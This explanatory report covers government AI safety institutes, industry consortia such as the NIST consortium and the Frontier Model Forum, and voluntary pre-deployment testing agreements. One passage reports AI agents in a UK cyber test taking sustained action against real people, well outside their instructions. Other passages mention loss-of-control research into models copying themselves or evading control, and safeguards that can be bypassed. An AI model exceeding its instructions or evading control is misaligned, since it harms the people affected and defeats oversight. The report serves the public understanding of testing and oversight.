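# Industry consortia and voluntary participation in national AI safety testing

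## Who tests AI models for governments, and why companies' consent matters

Several governments run a public body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. These bodies are usually called safety institutes, though their official names differ and keep changing. Britain's institute and its American counterpart, a centre inside the US standards agency NIST, test new models before companies release them. Neither can order a company to hand over a model. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and their competitors take part voluntarily, so what these two governments learn first-hand about unreleased models depends on how much access the companies give.

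The models in question are frontier models, general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A single model can write software, explain a laboratory procedure and work through a long computer task by itself. The abilities that make it worth paying for are largely the ones that worry governments. For example, a model that can find software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers.

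### What a test looks for

In a pre-deployment test, a safety institute examines a model before the public can use it. Much of the test concerns misuse, with testers measuring how far the model could help someone break into computer systems or make a biological or chemical weapon. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the US centre's description of its own job, gives these as its examples of "demonstrable risks".

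Testers also attack the model's safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse or block harmful requests. A model with dangerous capabilities may still be fairly safe to sell if its safeguards hold, but they rarely hold completely. After two years of this work by British testers, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that safeguards were improving, but that protection varied from company to company and every system tested could still be bypassed in some way.

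The remaining worry is loss of control, where the model's own behaviour is dangerous even without a malicious user. The research areas on the AI Security Institute's *About* page include whether a system can conduct AI research or copy itself without help, manipulate people, or evade attempts to control it.

### Why testers need the maker

Most of the leading American models are closed, meaning that the company keeps the model's parameters (the numbers produced by training) on its own servers and customers send requests to the model over the internet. Before a model is released, outsiders cannot send it requests unless the company gives them access.

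After release, a government could buy access to a model like any other customer, but it would be testing the model with its safeguards on, which can hide what the model is able to do. If the model refuses a tester's question about a pathogen, the tester can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or the safeguards blocked the answer. A criminal who later gets around the safeguards would have access to any such knowledge. Developers therefore frequently give the US centre versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Only the developer of a closed model can supply such a version.

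An institute can test an open-weight model on its own machines without the maker's help, because anyone can download the model's parameters. The US centre has assessed several Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, according to NIST's news list. But institutes can do this only after the parameters are public, when everyone else can download them too and the company cannot recall them. To test an open-weight model before release, a government needs the maker's cooperation, as it does for a closed one.

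The British institute has no legal power to compel companies to share models, and giving it that power would take legislation, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The paper also describes how fragile the voluntary arrangement proved in September 2026, when, according to Politico, the White House asked the leading companies to withhold new models from the British until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Washington had dropped the request. A foreign institute therefore needs the company to be willing and the company's own government not to object.

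### The testing bodies

**United Kingdom.** Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to the institute's older web pages. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The institute does not seek to act as a regulator, and its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) disclaims any attempt to mandate requirements for developers.

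In August 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) had taken sustained action against real people during a cyber test, well outside their instructions. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened the agents' internet access, added live monitoring and could resume most of its evaluation work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

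**United States.** The American body has had three names. The government announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented this as the same core mission under a new name. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). By 30 September, NIST had retitled its general AI page *Super intelligence* (2017), and by 12 October the British institute was using the centre's new name. Officially, "super intelligence" here covers AI systems generally, including those on sale now, rather than a machine that surpasses people at everything.

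Under its last two names, the centre has been industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. Its agreements with companies are voluntary, and the evaluations it leads are unclassified. Its job also includes representing American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. The White House has built a separate voluntary scheme to measure the hacking ability of the most advanced American models. It settled the details in August 2026, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*).

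**European Union.** Unlike other government testers, the EU AI Office, which the European Commission set up in early 2024, does not depend on companies' consent. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and access to models, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Those figures come from WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

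The European Commission's *Article 92* page lists the conditions on this power. The office must first consult a board. It may then evaluate a model to judge whether the company complies with the law, if the documents it has obtained are not enough, or to investigate risks on a European scale, in particular after an alert from its scientific panel. Its request for access, which can extend to source code, must include a legal basis, reasons and a deadline. Article 92 is therefore a procedure for investigating models that somebody already has doubts about, and it does not require every new model to pass a test before launch.

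**Japan.** The Japan AI Safety Institute was set up in February 2024. Twelve ministries and agencies and five related organisations take part in it, according to a presentation by the institute (2026). It mostly produces guidance for others, such as handbooks on evaluation and on red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

**Singapore.** On 22 May 2024 Singapore designated an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI Safety Institute (NTU, *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute*, 2024). The institute is still based there and works with the country's media and technology regulator. Its *About Us* page describes tests in many languages and tests of AI agents, done largely with other countries' institutes to improve testing methods.

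**South Korea.** The Korea AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024, a month before parliament passed the AI Basic Act, which calls for such a body, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. A consortium of 24 companies and institutions started the same day as the institute. The institute's first director insisted in Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* that it was not a regulator. The institute kept the results of its model tests private for a year and a half. In June 2026 it decided to publish them in stages, according to ZDNet Korea's *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (이, 2026).

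**Canada.** The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute also dates from November 2024. The federal industry department leads it and the National Research Council supplies research capacity, according to the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. Its abbreviation, CAISI, was also the American centre's between 2025 and 2026, so it is easy to misread in documents from those years. Canada NewsWire's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026) announced a cooperation agreement that the Canadian and Korean institutes signed in July 2026, both under their original names.

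All these bodies belong to an international network, as do Australia, France and Kenya. It first met in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations*. The new name fits the network's work, which is on how to test models. The network has no authority over any model's release.

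### Three ways for a company to take part

A company can join a consortium, sign a testing agreement or make a public pledge. These commit the company to very different things, but news coverage tends to describe them all as "working with government on safety".

A government-convened consortium is a group of companies, universities and other bodies that an agency assembles to develop measurement methods and standards. NIST's consortium had more than 280 members by March 2025. With few exceptions, NIST asks each member to sign a research contract called a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA), according to *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)*. Members help write guidelines, build test environments and design benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring. The published list of work areas does not oblige members to submit models for testing.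 Companies also run their own consortia, such as the Frontier Model Forum, to share safety information and practices.

In a testing agreement, a company gives a safety institute access to its models on negotiated terms. By May 2026 the US centre had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released.

A pledge is a public statement of what a company intends to do. It is easy to make, and the company usually decides when it has done enough, though critics can later compare the company's conduct with what it pledged.

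In July 2023, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, made a pledge to the White House and helped found the Frontier Model Forum. It was a member of the NIST consortium when the consortium started work in February 2024. In August 2024 it signed a testing agreement with the US centre, and in November the AI Security Institute announced that British and American testers had jointly examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The American government got early access to that model through the testing agreement. Anthropic's pledge and consortium membership did not require it to give that access.

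### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

Seven companies made the first commitments, to the White House, in July 2023. Fifteen had signed up by the end of that year, and the White House announced Apple as the sixteenth in July 2024. The companies promised internal and external security testing of their systems before release, partly by independent experts, covering risks including biological and cyber ones. The text did not specify that a government would be one of the outside testers.

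At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England on 2 November 2023, a group of governments and leading AI companies reached an understanding that both had a part in testing the next generation of models, before and after release, for dangers to national security, safety and society. The summit's chair issued the understanding as a statement. It set no level of access or minimum time for the tests, and it did not specify what should happen if a model did badly.

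Sixteen companies then signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, including the Chinese company Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). They promised to assess the risks of their frontier models, including before deployment, and to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". The text's examples of suitable evaluators are independent third parties, a company's home government, and other bodies that government deems appropriate. For an American company, the British institute would therefore be one of these other bodies only if the US government deemed it appropriate. On that reading, the White House request of September 2026 did not conflict with what the companies had signed in Seoul.

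### "Is it dangerous to release?" and "How does it compare?"

Safety institutes publish similar-looking results from tests with different purposes. Some tests assess whether a particular model is dangerous to release. For these, the testers need the model early, preferably with its safeguards off for part of the work. They put great effort into elicitation, which means using tools, prompts and repeated attempts to bring out the most the model can do, because a weak attempt could make a dangerous model look harmless. The result is useful to the company while it can still add safeguards or delay the launch.

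Other tests compare models or testing methods. These tests should give the models the same tasks under the same conditions, and the models can be months old. In 2026, the AI Security Institute found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A government can use this gap to judge how long it has before an ability spreads. But the gap doesn't show whether either model was safe to publish, since a model can trail the leaders and still be good enough at hacking to do damage.

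In a joint testing exercise, several countries' institutes run the same tests on the same models to compare and improve their methods. For instance, Singapore and Canada have checked whether AI models that grade other models' answers do so consistently across languages. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) introduced the network's guidance for evaluators, which is also meant to make results comparable.

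The number of countries involved in a test does not show what it was meant to find out. Britain and the United States jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024. In July 2026 they jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3, and the AI Security Institute presented the result as a ranking, with Kimi K3 behind the leading closed American models at cyber tasks.

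## What industry consortia contribute to government testing

Industry consortia mainly help governments work out how to test AI models. Their members comment on draft standards, compare methods and warn one another about threats. Safety institutes test specific unreleased models outside the consortia, under agreements with individual companies.

The two main consortia are American and have little in common. NIST runs the larger one, whose members range from AI developers to banks and universities. The other, the Frontier Model Forum, belongs to six large AI developers, which use it partly to share information too sensitive to publish.

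### The NIST consortium from 2023 to 2026

NIST announced its consortium on 2 November 2023, three days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety. In the founding notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), NIST invited companies, universities and non-profit organisations to help build "a new measurement science" for AI. In practice that means agreed ways of finding out what a system can do and how far people can rely on it. The notice listed nine tasks, from guidance on red-teaming to tools for authenticating digital content. Members could contribute expertise, models, data, infrastructure or rooms for workshops.

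NIST received more than 600 letters of interest in the 75 days it allowed. The consortium had more than 200 members by February 2024 and more than 280 by March 2025. The first membership list included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, but also Pfizer, the tractor maker Deere, the New York Public Library and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation. Specialist testers such as METR and Apollo Research also joined.

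It is much harder to find out what these members then did. They first met in person in December 2024. When the consortium returned in May 2026, FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* noted that NIST had published no records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments. NIST expected the work to resume "in earnest" only in August 2026, which suggests that little had been happening.

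On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium, called for new members and widened its purpose to include promoting the use of American AI technology. A recommendation in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 prompted the relaunch.

### Joining, and what members sign

Any organisation with relevant technical ability can apply, including foreign ones, but individuals cannot. Applicants send a letter of interest describing the role they want, their expertise and the products, data or models they would use. They should leave out trade secrets, because NIST will not treat the letter as confidential. NIST then screens the applicants and chooses among complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis. NIST (2026) expects to review new applications about twice a year.

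Most successful applicants then sign a research contract called a CRADA. By law, the federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but it cannot pay its partner. The consortium's CRADA must name everyone who will take part, including anyone who helps informally or briefly. Someone new to a member's team cannot take part until NIST completes an amendment naming them. Existing members did not have to reapply in 2026, but they had to sign an amendment accepting the new scope.

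The amended contract also controls what members say in public. It gives them a single approved statement about the consortium, and NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* threaten "appropriate action" against members who go beyond it. Members can repost NIST's announcements, but they must send NIST drafts of opinion articles for clearance before publishing them.

A rule like this is sensible, because a company could otherwise advertise its membership as a government seal of approval. But the rule also means that a member needs NIST's permission to tell the public that its task group has stalled. In 2023 NIST promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". By October 2026 NIST had dropped that phrase from its page for applicants, and it now gives the complete list of activities only to members.

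### The six task groups

NIST divided the relaunched consortium into six groups, each with its own assignment.

| Task group | What it is to produce |
|---|---|
| Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation Zero Draft | Tools for judging whether an AI system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use, and draft standards for private standards bodies |
| Annotation for AI Risks and Validity | A tool kit for assessing risks and impacts, for use in NIST's ARIA research programme |
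| AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods | A prioritised account of gaps, barriers and open questions in the science of evaluation |
| Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) | Remedies for misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, developed with IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm |
| AI Documentation Cards | Standard templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests |
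| Chemical and Biological Security | Shared insights on ways to measure and evaluate AI in this field |

Most of these are general tools that would help a hospital buying software as much as a government worried about weapons. Only the chemical and biological group focuses on one of the main dangers covered by pre-deployment tests, and its assignment is the vaguest of the six.

The consortium may later do more sensitive work. According to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), NIST can set up separate groups for national-security research, choose which members take part and impose extra security requirements. NIST planned to decide the requirements for classified work after the relaunch.

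### Why membership is not a model test

The approved statement for members includes the sentence "NIST does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium". The consortium develops methods, and the US centre tests models.

Members can still contribute models, and the 2023 notice provided for evaluations of "test systems and prototypes" to inform later measurement work. For example, a task group might run a member's chatbot through two scoring methods to see whether they agree. The group would learn about the scoring methods, but it would not be approving the chatbot for sale.

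The sentence is limited to work "under this Consortium" because NIST does evaluate AI products elsewhere. The US centre is responsible for frontier models, as MeriTalk noted in its report on the relaunch, and tests them under separate agreements. NIST announced the first of these in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. NIST also has a newer platform that grades models in selected areas using its own data, as Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*.

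ARIA, the research programme that one of the task groups supports, comes closest to blurring this line. Outside parties submit models, and NIST measures how robust the models are. However, NIST's agreement with these parties rules out using ARIA for oversight or certification.

A company can therefore belong to the consortium for years without any government examining its models. Conversely, Elon Musk's company xAI was not among the first members but had a testing agreement with the US centre by May 2026.

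### Following one draft towards a test

NIST's "zero drafts" are the easiest output to follow. A zero draft is a preliminary standard that NIST makes as complete as it can, then gives to private standards bodies. NIST started the project in March 2025 because people kept asking for AI standards to be written quickly and with help from a much wider range of experts, two goals that are hard to reconcile.

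NIST first asks which topics to cover. It then publishes an outline, collects comments, writes a draft and revises it before submitting it to a standards body. Two topics, testing and the documentation of models and datasets, got through the first stage.

The documentation draft is further along. NIST published it in July 2026 as *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) and invited comments until 16 September. It includes templates that a company can fill in to describe a model or dataset to the public. Its "requirements" bind only those who choose to claim to follow the standard.

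Consortium members can influence the text of a draft standard, but so can others. Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts* lists the consortium as one of four sources of input, alongside email, listening sessions arranged by outside organisations, and a working group on standards coordination. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, submitted written comments on the outline. Richards, who wrote them, wanted a standard that reflects how businesses operate and supports their competitiveness. Written comments like these become part of the public record, but NIST has published nothing comparable about what was said in the consortium, so an outsider cannot tell which changes members obtained.

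After the final revision, the draft goes to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in international AI standards work. The committee may propose it to the responsible international subcommittee, which may accept it and then rewrite it by consensus. NIST expects to be "just one voice among many" at that point.

The public record ends there. The foreword to the draft describes a route to a voluntary international standard and gives the text no role in the US centre's tests, although better documentation of how a company trained a model would help government testers decide how to probe it. The draft also covers only a model's architecture and parameters, not the separate filters that check its output, which are among the safeguards that government testers attack. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that there is too little literature on documenting whole systems to base a standard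 on, and they ask reviewers whether to widen the scope.

A standard on testing would be more useful to a safety institute, but at the end of July 2026 its draft was still an outline. The standard will offer a general framework for planning and carrying out tests, without focusing on specific methods, so a company could presumably follow it and still run a weak test for biological risks.

### The chemical and biological group

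The public record is shorter for the chemical and biological group. The consortium's first members included several organisations with relevant expertise, such as SecureBio, Gryphon Scientific and the RAND Corporation. In 2024, the US institute asked the public for information on AI models for chemistry and biology, and the Frontier Model Forum (2024) replied that December from the standpoint of general-purpose AI. The next public sign of the group is NIST's announcement in May 2026 that the group was restarting.

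Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed set of test questions about pathogens would show an attacker which knowledge matters most. But NIST could say how often the group met, which kinds of methods it compared and whether the US centre has adopted any of them. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell whether the group has improved any government test.

### Has the consortium dropped safety?

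The word "safety" was dropped from the consortium's name in 2026, but the change of direction began earlier. In March 2025, NIST sent members a revised cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). According to Biometric Update, a trade news site, it contained instructions for scientists who work with the US institute to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives.

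The list of skills that NIST seeks from members changed in the same way. By October 2026 NIST had removed seven of the 17 entries on the 2023 list: safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, fairness, red-teaming, sociotechnical methods and the study of how people and AI work together. It had added one, security vulnerabilities. Five of the ten remaining original entries had mentioned AI, and in all five NIST had replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence", following the administration's new vocabulary.

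Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, traces the problem further back, to the Biden years. Oduro works for Data & Society, a research institute that was one of the first members. At the planning workshop in November 2023, Oduro asked for every working group to consider bias and discrimination. NIST did not do this, and the one proposed group on society and technology became a group on safety and security. Oduro thinks the administration's disregard for academics and civil society has made successful collaboration hard to imagine.

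The objection is strong on discrimination, because even the group with "Bias Effects" in its name has no published task on the unfair treatment of people. It is weaker on weapons and hacking, which governments now call security issues. The chemical and biological group survived, and the US centre kept testing models for these dangers under its new names. Removing red-teaming from the list is the strangest change, because government testers rely on it heavily.

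### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit founded in July 2023. By June 2026 its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and it had allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations, according to its director's testimony (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). It has a policy against lobbying. The Forum and all six companies also joined the NIST consortium at the start.

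The Forum's membership overlaps only partly with the companies whose models the US centre tests. Amazon and Meta belonged to the Forum but were not on the list of companies with testing agreements in May 2026, while xAI was on that list but not in the Forum.

The Forum's most distinctive product is an agreement that all its members signed in March 2025. Under it they can tell one another about three kinds of problem, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes:

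- weaknesses in a model, such as a jailbreak, which is a way of getting past its safeguards
- threats, such as a group that is trying to gain access to models or manipulate them
- worrying capabilities, for instance in biological weapons, hacking or acting without human control

Competitors that exchange information privately risk violating antitrust law. The Frontier Model Forum spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers on the scope of its information-sharing agreement, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

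By February 2026, members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. The update contains no numbers or examples, so readers cannot tell how much members shared or whether any company held back its most embarrassing findings. The full agreement is not public either, and a commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out that this leaves open whether or how the Forum would enforce it.

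The Forum has also used this exchange to prepare guidance and evaluation datasets on "dual-use prompts", which are requests in biology or cybersecurity that could come from a researcher or an attacker. Such datasets would be useful to a safety institute because companies see far more real misuse than government testers do. In February 2026 the Forum promised to share more about the datasets later in the year.

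Consortia also publish some of their work. In early 2025 the Frontier Model Forum published briefs on thresholds for safety frameworks and on reporting tiers for biological safety evaluations. Later that year it published technical reports on how companies measure dangerous abilities in models and on the use of outside assessors. These publications give government testers and companies a common vocabulary, although companies are free to ignore them.

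The Forum advises the safety institutes but does not give them models. No government is a party to the information-sharing agreement, so if one company warns the others about a jailbreak, a safety institute hears of it only if somebody decides to pass it on. The Forum's founding mandate included secure channels to governments, but in February 2026 the Forum still listed these among its plans, to be built "as needed".

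For now, companies talk to governments individually. A brief by the Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes how a developer might tell an agency about a new capability or early red-teaming results, informally and on terms that both sides accept. In testimony to a House subcommittee in June 2026, Meserole said that many developers already had such channels, including to the US centre. He advised Congress to strengthen these channels instead of creating new institutions. He also asked for clear guidance on antitrust and export-control law, and on when the government might have to disclose what companies tell it in confidence.

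The advice suits the Forum, which runs one of the existing channels. It is also reasonable in an emergency, when officials will phone people they already know. But strengthening voluntary channels would not help a government get information that a company prefers not to share.

### Consortia in other countries

South Korea's arrangement is the most like the American one. The 24 members of its consortium include large technology companies such as Naver and KT, as well as universities and research bodies. They work with the Korea AI Safety Institute on research, policy and evaluation. The consortium is much smaller than NIST's and closer to the people who do the testing, since the institute also runs its own programme of model tests.

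Singapore focuses on AI products already in use. Its media and technology regulator set up the AI Verify Foundation in 2023, with Google, Microsoft and IBM among the leading members, to develop open-source testing tools. In February 2025 the foundation and the regulator started the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Each pair chose the risks that mattered for one application, such as a hospital's tool for summarising medical reports, and tested for them.

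The pilot found that suitable test data was rarely available in advance, so testers often had to create it. It also found that AI models can help grade other models' answers if people check the grading carefully. Both lessons apply to frontier testing too. But a pilot like this one, which checks whether a hospital's summaries are accurate, cannot show whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon.

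Japan has no single body like NIST's consortium. Its AI safety institute brings companies into working groups in fields such as healthcare and robotics, where they try out safety evaluations in practice. This suits the institute, which mostly writes guidance and can learn from the groups where that guidance fails.

The United Kingdom relies on direct agreements between the AI Security Institute and individual companies. It has tested many frontier models, which is good evidence that a government can do so without a large consortium. But the UK lacks a standing forum where smaller companies, customers and critics can comment on the testing methods.

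### Do companies shape the tests they will face?

Companies could steer the methods of all these bodies towards tests that their own products pass. Members have been fairly open about their interests. In NIST's *AISIC Member Perspectives*, Amazon said it hoped to help inform international standards "in the interest of our customers". Adobe looked forward to working on the authentication of digital content, where it leads an initiative and promotes a technical standard.

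This would matter even if a company acted in good faith. Its engineers will naturally propose the measurements they already make, which are cheap for their employer but may be expensive for a smaller rival. The engineers may also miss dangers the company has never looked for. And if a company knows the test questions in advance, it can train its model to answer them well without making it safer.

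Governments would find it hard to write good tests without AI developers. They know how their models work and where they fail, and they hold records of real attacks. A standard achieves little if nobody uses it, and companies are more likely to adopt one they helped to write. Amironesei and Dunietz report that the demand for standard documentation came most notably from industry, which wanted to save time and effort. That demand makes adoption more likely and shows how much industry influences which standards NIST writes first.

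Broad membership also helps, because banks and hospitals buy AI systems and are harmed when those systems fail, so they have reason to want demanding tests. The NIST consortium has many such members, along with universities and civil-society groups. The Frontier Model Forum has none, and its datasets on dual-use prompts come from the same six companies whose models they could be used to judge. A safety institute that uses these datasets should add its own questions and keep those secret.

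Among the American arrangements, the zero drafts offer the best protection because anyone can read them and object. The NIST task groups are broad but lack this openness. No public evidence shows that a company has used the consortium to weaken a government test, but such evidence would be unlikely to surface because so little is published about the groups' work.

Keeping the writing of methods separate from the testing of models also limits the damage a company can do. A company that weakens a general framework gains little if the US centre designs its own test of the company's next model.

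Under a White House plan from autumn 2026, the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, may allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). AI developers would then set standards for themselves, rather than advising the agency that writes them, as they do in the NIST consortium.

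## What companies agree to when they submit a model

A company that submits a model to the British or American government still decides when to release it. Neither government has described an agreement that gives its testers a veto. The agreements cover which version of the model the testers get, which officials can use it and who hears the results. Since June 2026 the White House has been building a second American scheme to test only models' hacking ability, and companies have found it harder to refuse than its voluntary terms suggest.

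### The American agreements of August 2024

On 29 August 2024 NIST announced that the US AI Safety Institute, as the US centre was then called, had signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. They were the first such agreements between the American government and AI developers. NIST published a summary of the terms but not the memoranda.

Each company was to give the institute access to its major new models before and after public release. The two sides would also study how to measure a model's abilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

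These terms leave much undefined. Access "before release" could mean two months or two days. NIST did not say who decides whether an upgrade counts as a major new model. The institute's suggestions were advisory, and nothing in the summary would have let it delay a launch. Agencies usually choose a memorandum of understanding when they don't intend to create legally enforceable duties.

Loose terms probably made the agreements easier to sign, because launch dates move when training goes badly and neither company had a long record of showing unreleased products to officials. Access after release was also useful, because companies keep adding tools to released models and attackers keep finding new ways around the safeguards.

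### What changed in May 2026

NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. It also said the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. OpenAI and Anthropic were the frontier developers with previously announced agreements, though NIST did not name the earlier partners in that passage.

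The core of the deal remains in place. The centre gets models before their public release, can assess them again afterwards and does research with the companies. Most of what the announcement adds concerns national security.

NIST says developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, but this wording leaves open whether they have to.

The agreements also support testing in classified environments. The most realistic test questions about weapons or undisclosed software flaws can be secret, so officials can't send them to a company's ordinary servers, where its engineers could read them. Classified testing keeps the questions secret, but the company may learn that its model did something alarming without learning exactly what.

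Evaluators from across government may also join the tests, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). The centre convenes this group of government experts, which it set up in November 2024 with members from the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments. A company that signs with a standards agency is therefore also showing its model to defence and intelligence officials, some of whom may want to use the abilities the tests uncover.

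Limits on the use of test results therefore matter to a company. The announcement contains no such limits, although the agreements may. The purposes it lists include "voluntary product improvements" and a clear view of international AI competition. The second purpose goes well beyond the safety research announced in 2024. The U.S. government can also use tests of how dangerous American models are to judge how far they are ahead of China's.

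### Executive Order 14409, step by step

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3 sets up a voluntary review of models with such hacking abilities. The review does not cover biological weapons or loss of control, which the US centre and the British institute also worry about.

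Trump gave the job to the Treasury, the civilian cyber defence agency CISA, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign electronic intelligence and protects secret government networks. They had 60 days, and Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* gives the deadline as 1 August.

Officials first had to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber abilities of AI models and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Because the test tasks are secret, outsiders can't check whether the threshold makes sense. Officials are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no guarantee of seeing its own model's result.

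A developer can ask the government whether the order covers a model still under development. The director of the NSA decides, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of CISA and other defence officials. The order provides no way to appeal the decision.

NIST has only a small role in designing the scheme. The three lead agencies must consult the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director. This requirement was added late, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), which compared the signed order with a draft from May. Section 3 of the order does not mention the US centre, although the centre had been testing unreleased models for well over a year.

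The developer of a covered model can then give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The framework must protect the company's secrets and intellectual property, guard against hackers and untrustworthy insiders, and restrict how officials use and disclose what they see. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so if an official leaked a model's secrets, the company would have to rely on a separate contract or another law.

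The developer and the government next choose trusted partners, outside organisations that receive the model early to give defenders a head start. A bank, for example, could use the model to find and repair flaws in its own software before criminals get a similar one. Elsewhere in the order, Trump told officials to help critical infrastructure operators, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

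Choosing partners jointly also gives the government some influence over who benefits from a new product first. Early access makes an electricity company more secure, but a software company may also gain a commercial lead over its rivals.

Section 3 ends by ruling out its use to create a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. The White House stressed this in its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The clause applies only to that section, so it does not cancel powers officials have under other laws.

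### Thirty days before what?

Under the order, the 30-day access period comes before companies "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is itself a trusted partner, and the first to get the model. Press reports often describe the 30 days as a review before release, as *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) does, and many readers will take "release" to mean the public launch rather than release to trusted partners.

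Suppose a company plans to give a new model to selected banks on 1 October and put it on sale on 15 November. The government's 30 days could begin on 1 September, 75 days before the public launch. Counting back from the release to partners gives the same start date as counting back from the public launch only if both happen on the same day.

Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company could offer three days and still comply with the order. Section 3 doesn't require it to wait for the results before going ahead. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR.

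### The unpublished framework of August 2026

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a White House official who said the agencies finished the framework on time. On 4 August, officials presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to take part. The administration does not plan to publish the framework. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked for its release so that Congress could use it when writing legislation.

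Outsiders know the terms only from press reports, some of them based on unnamed sources. The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either condition.

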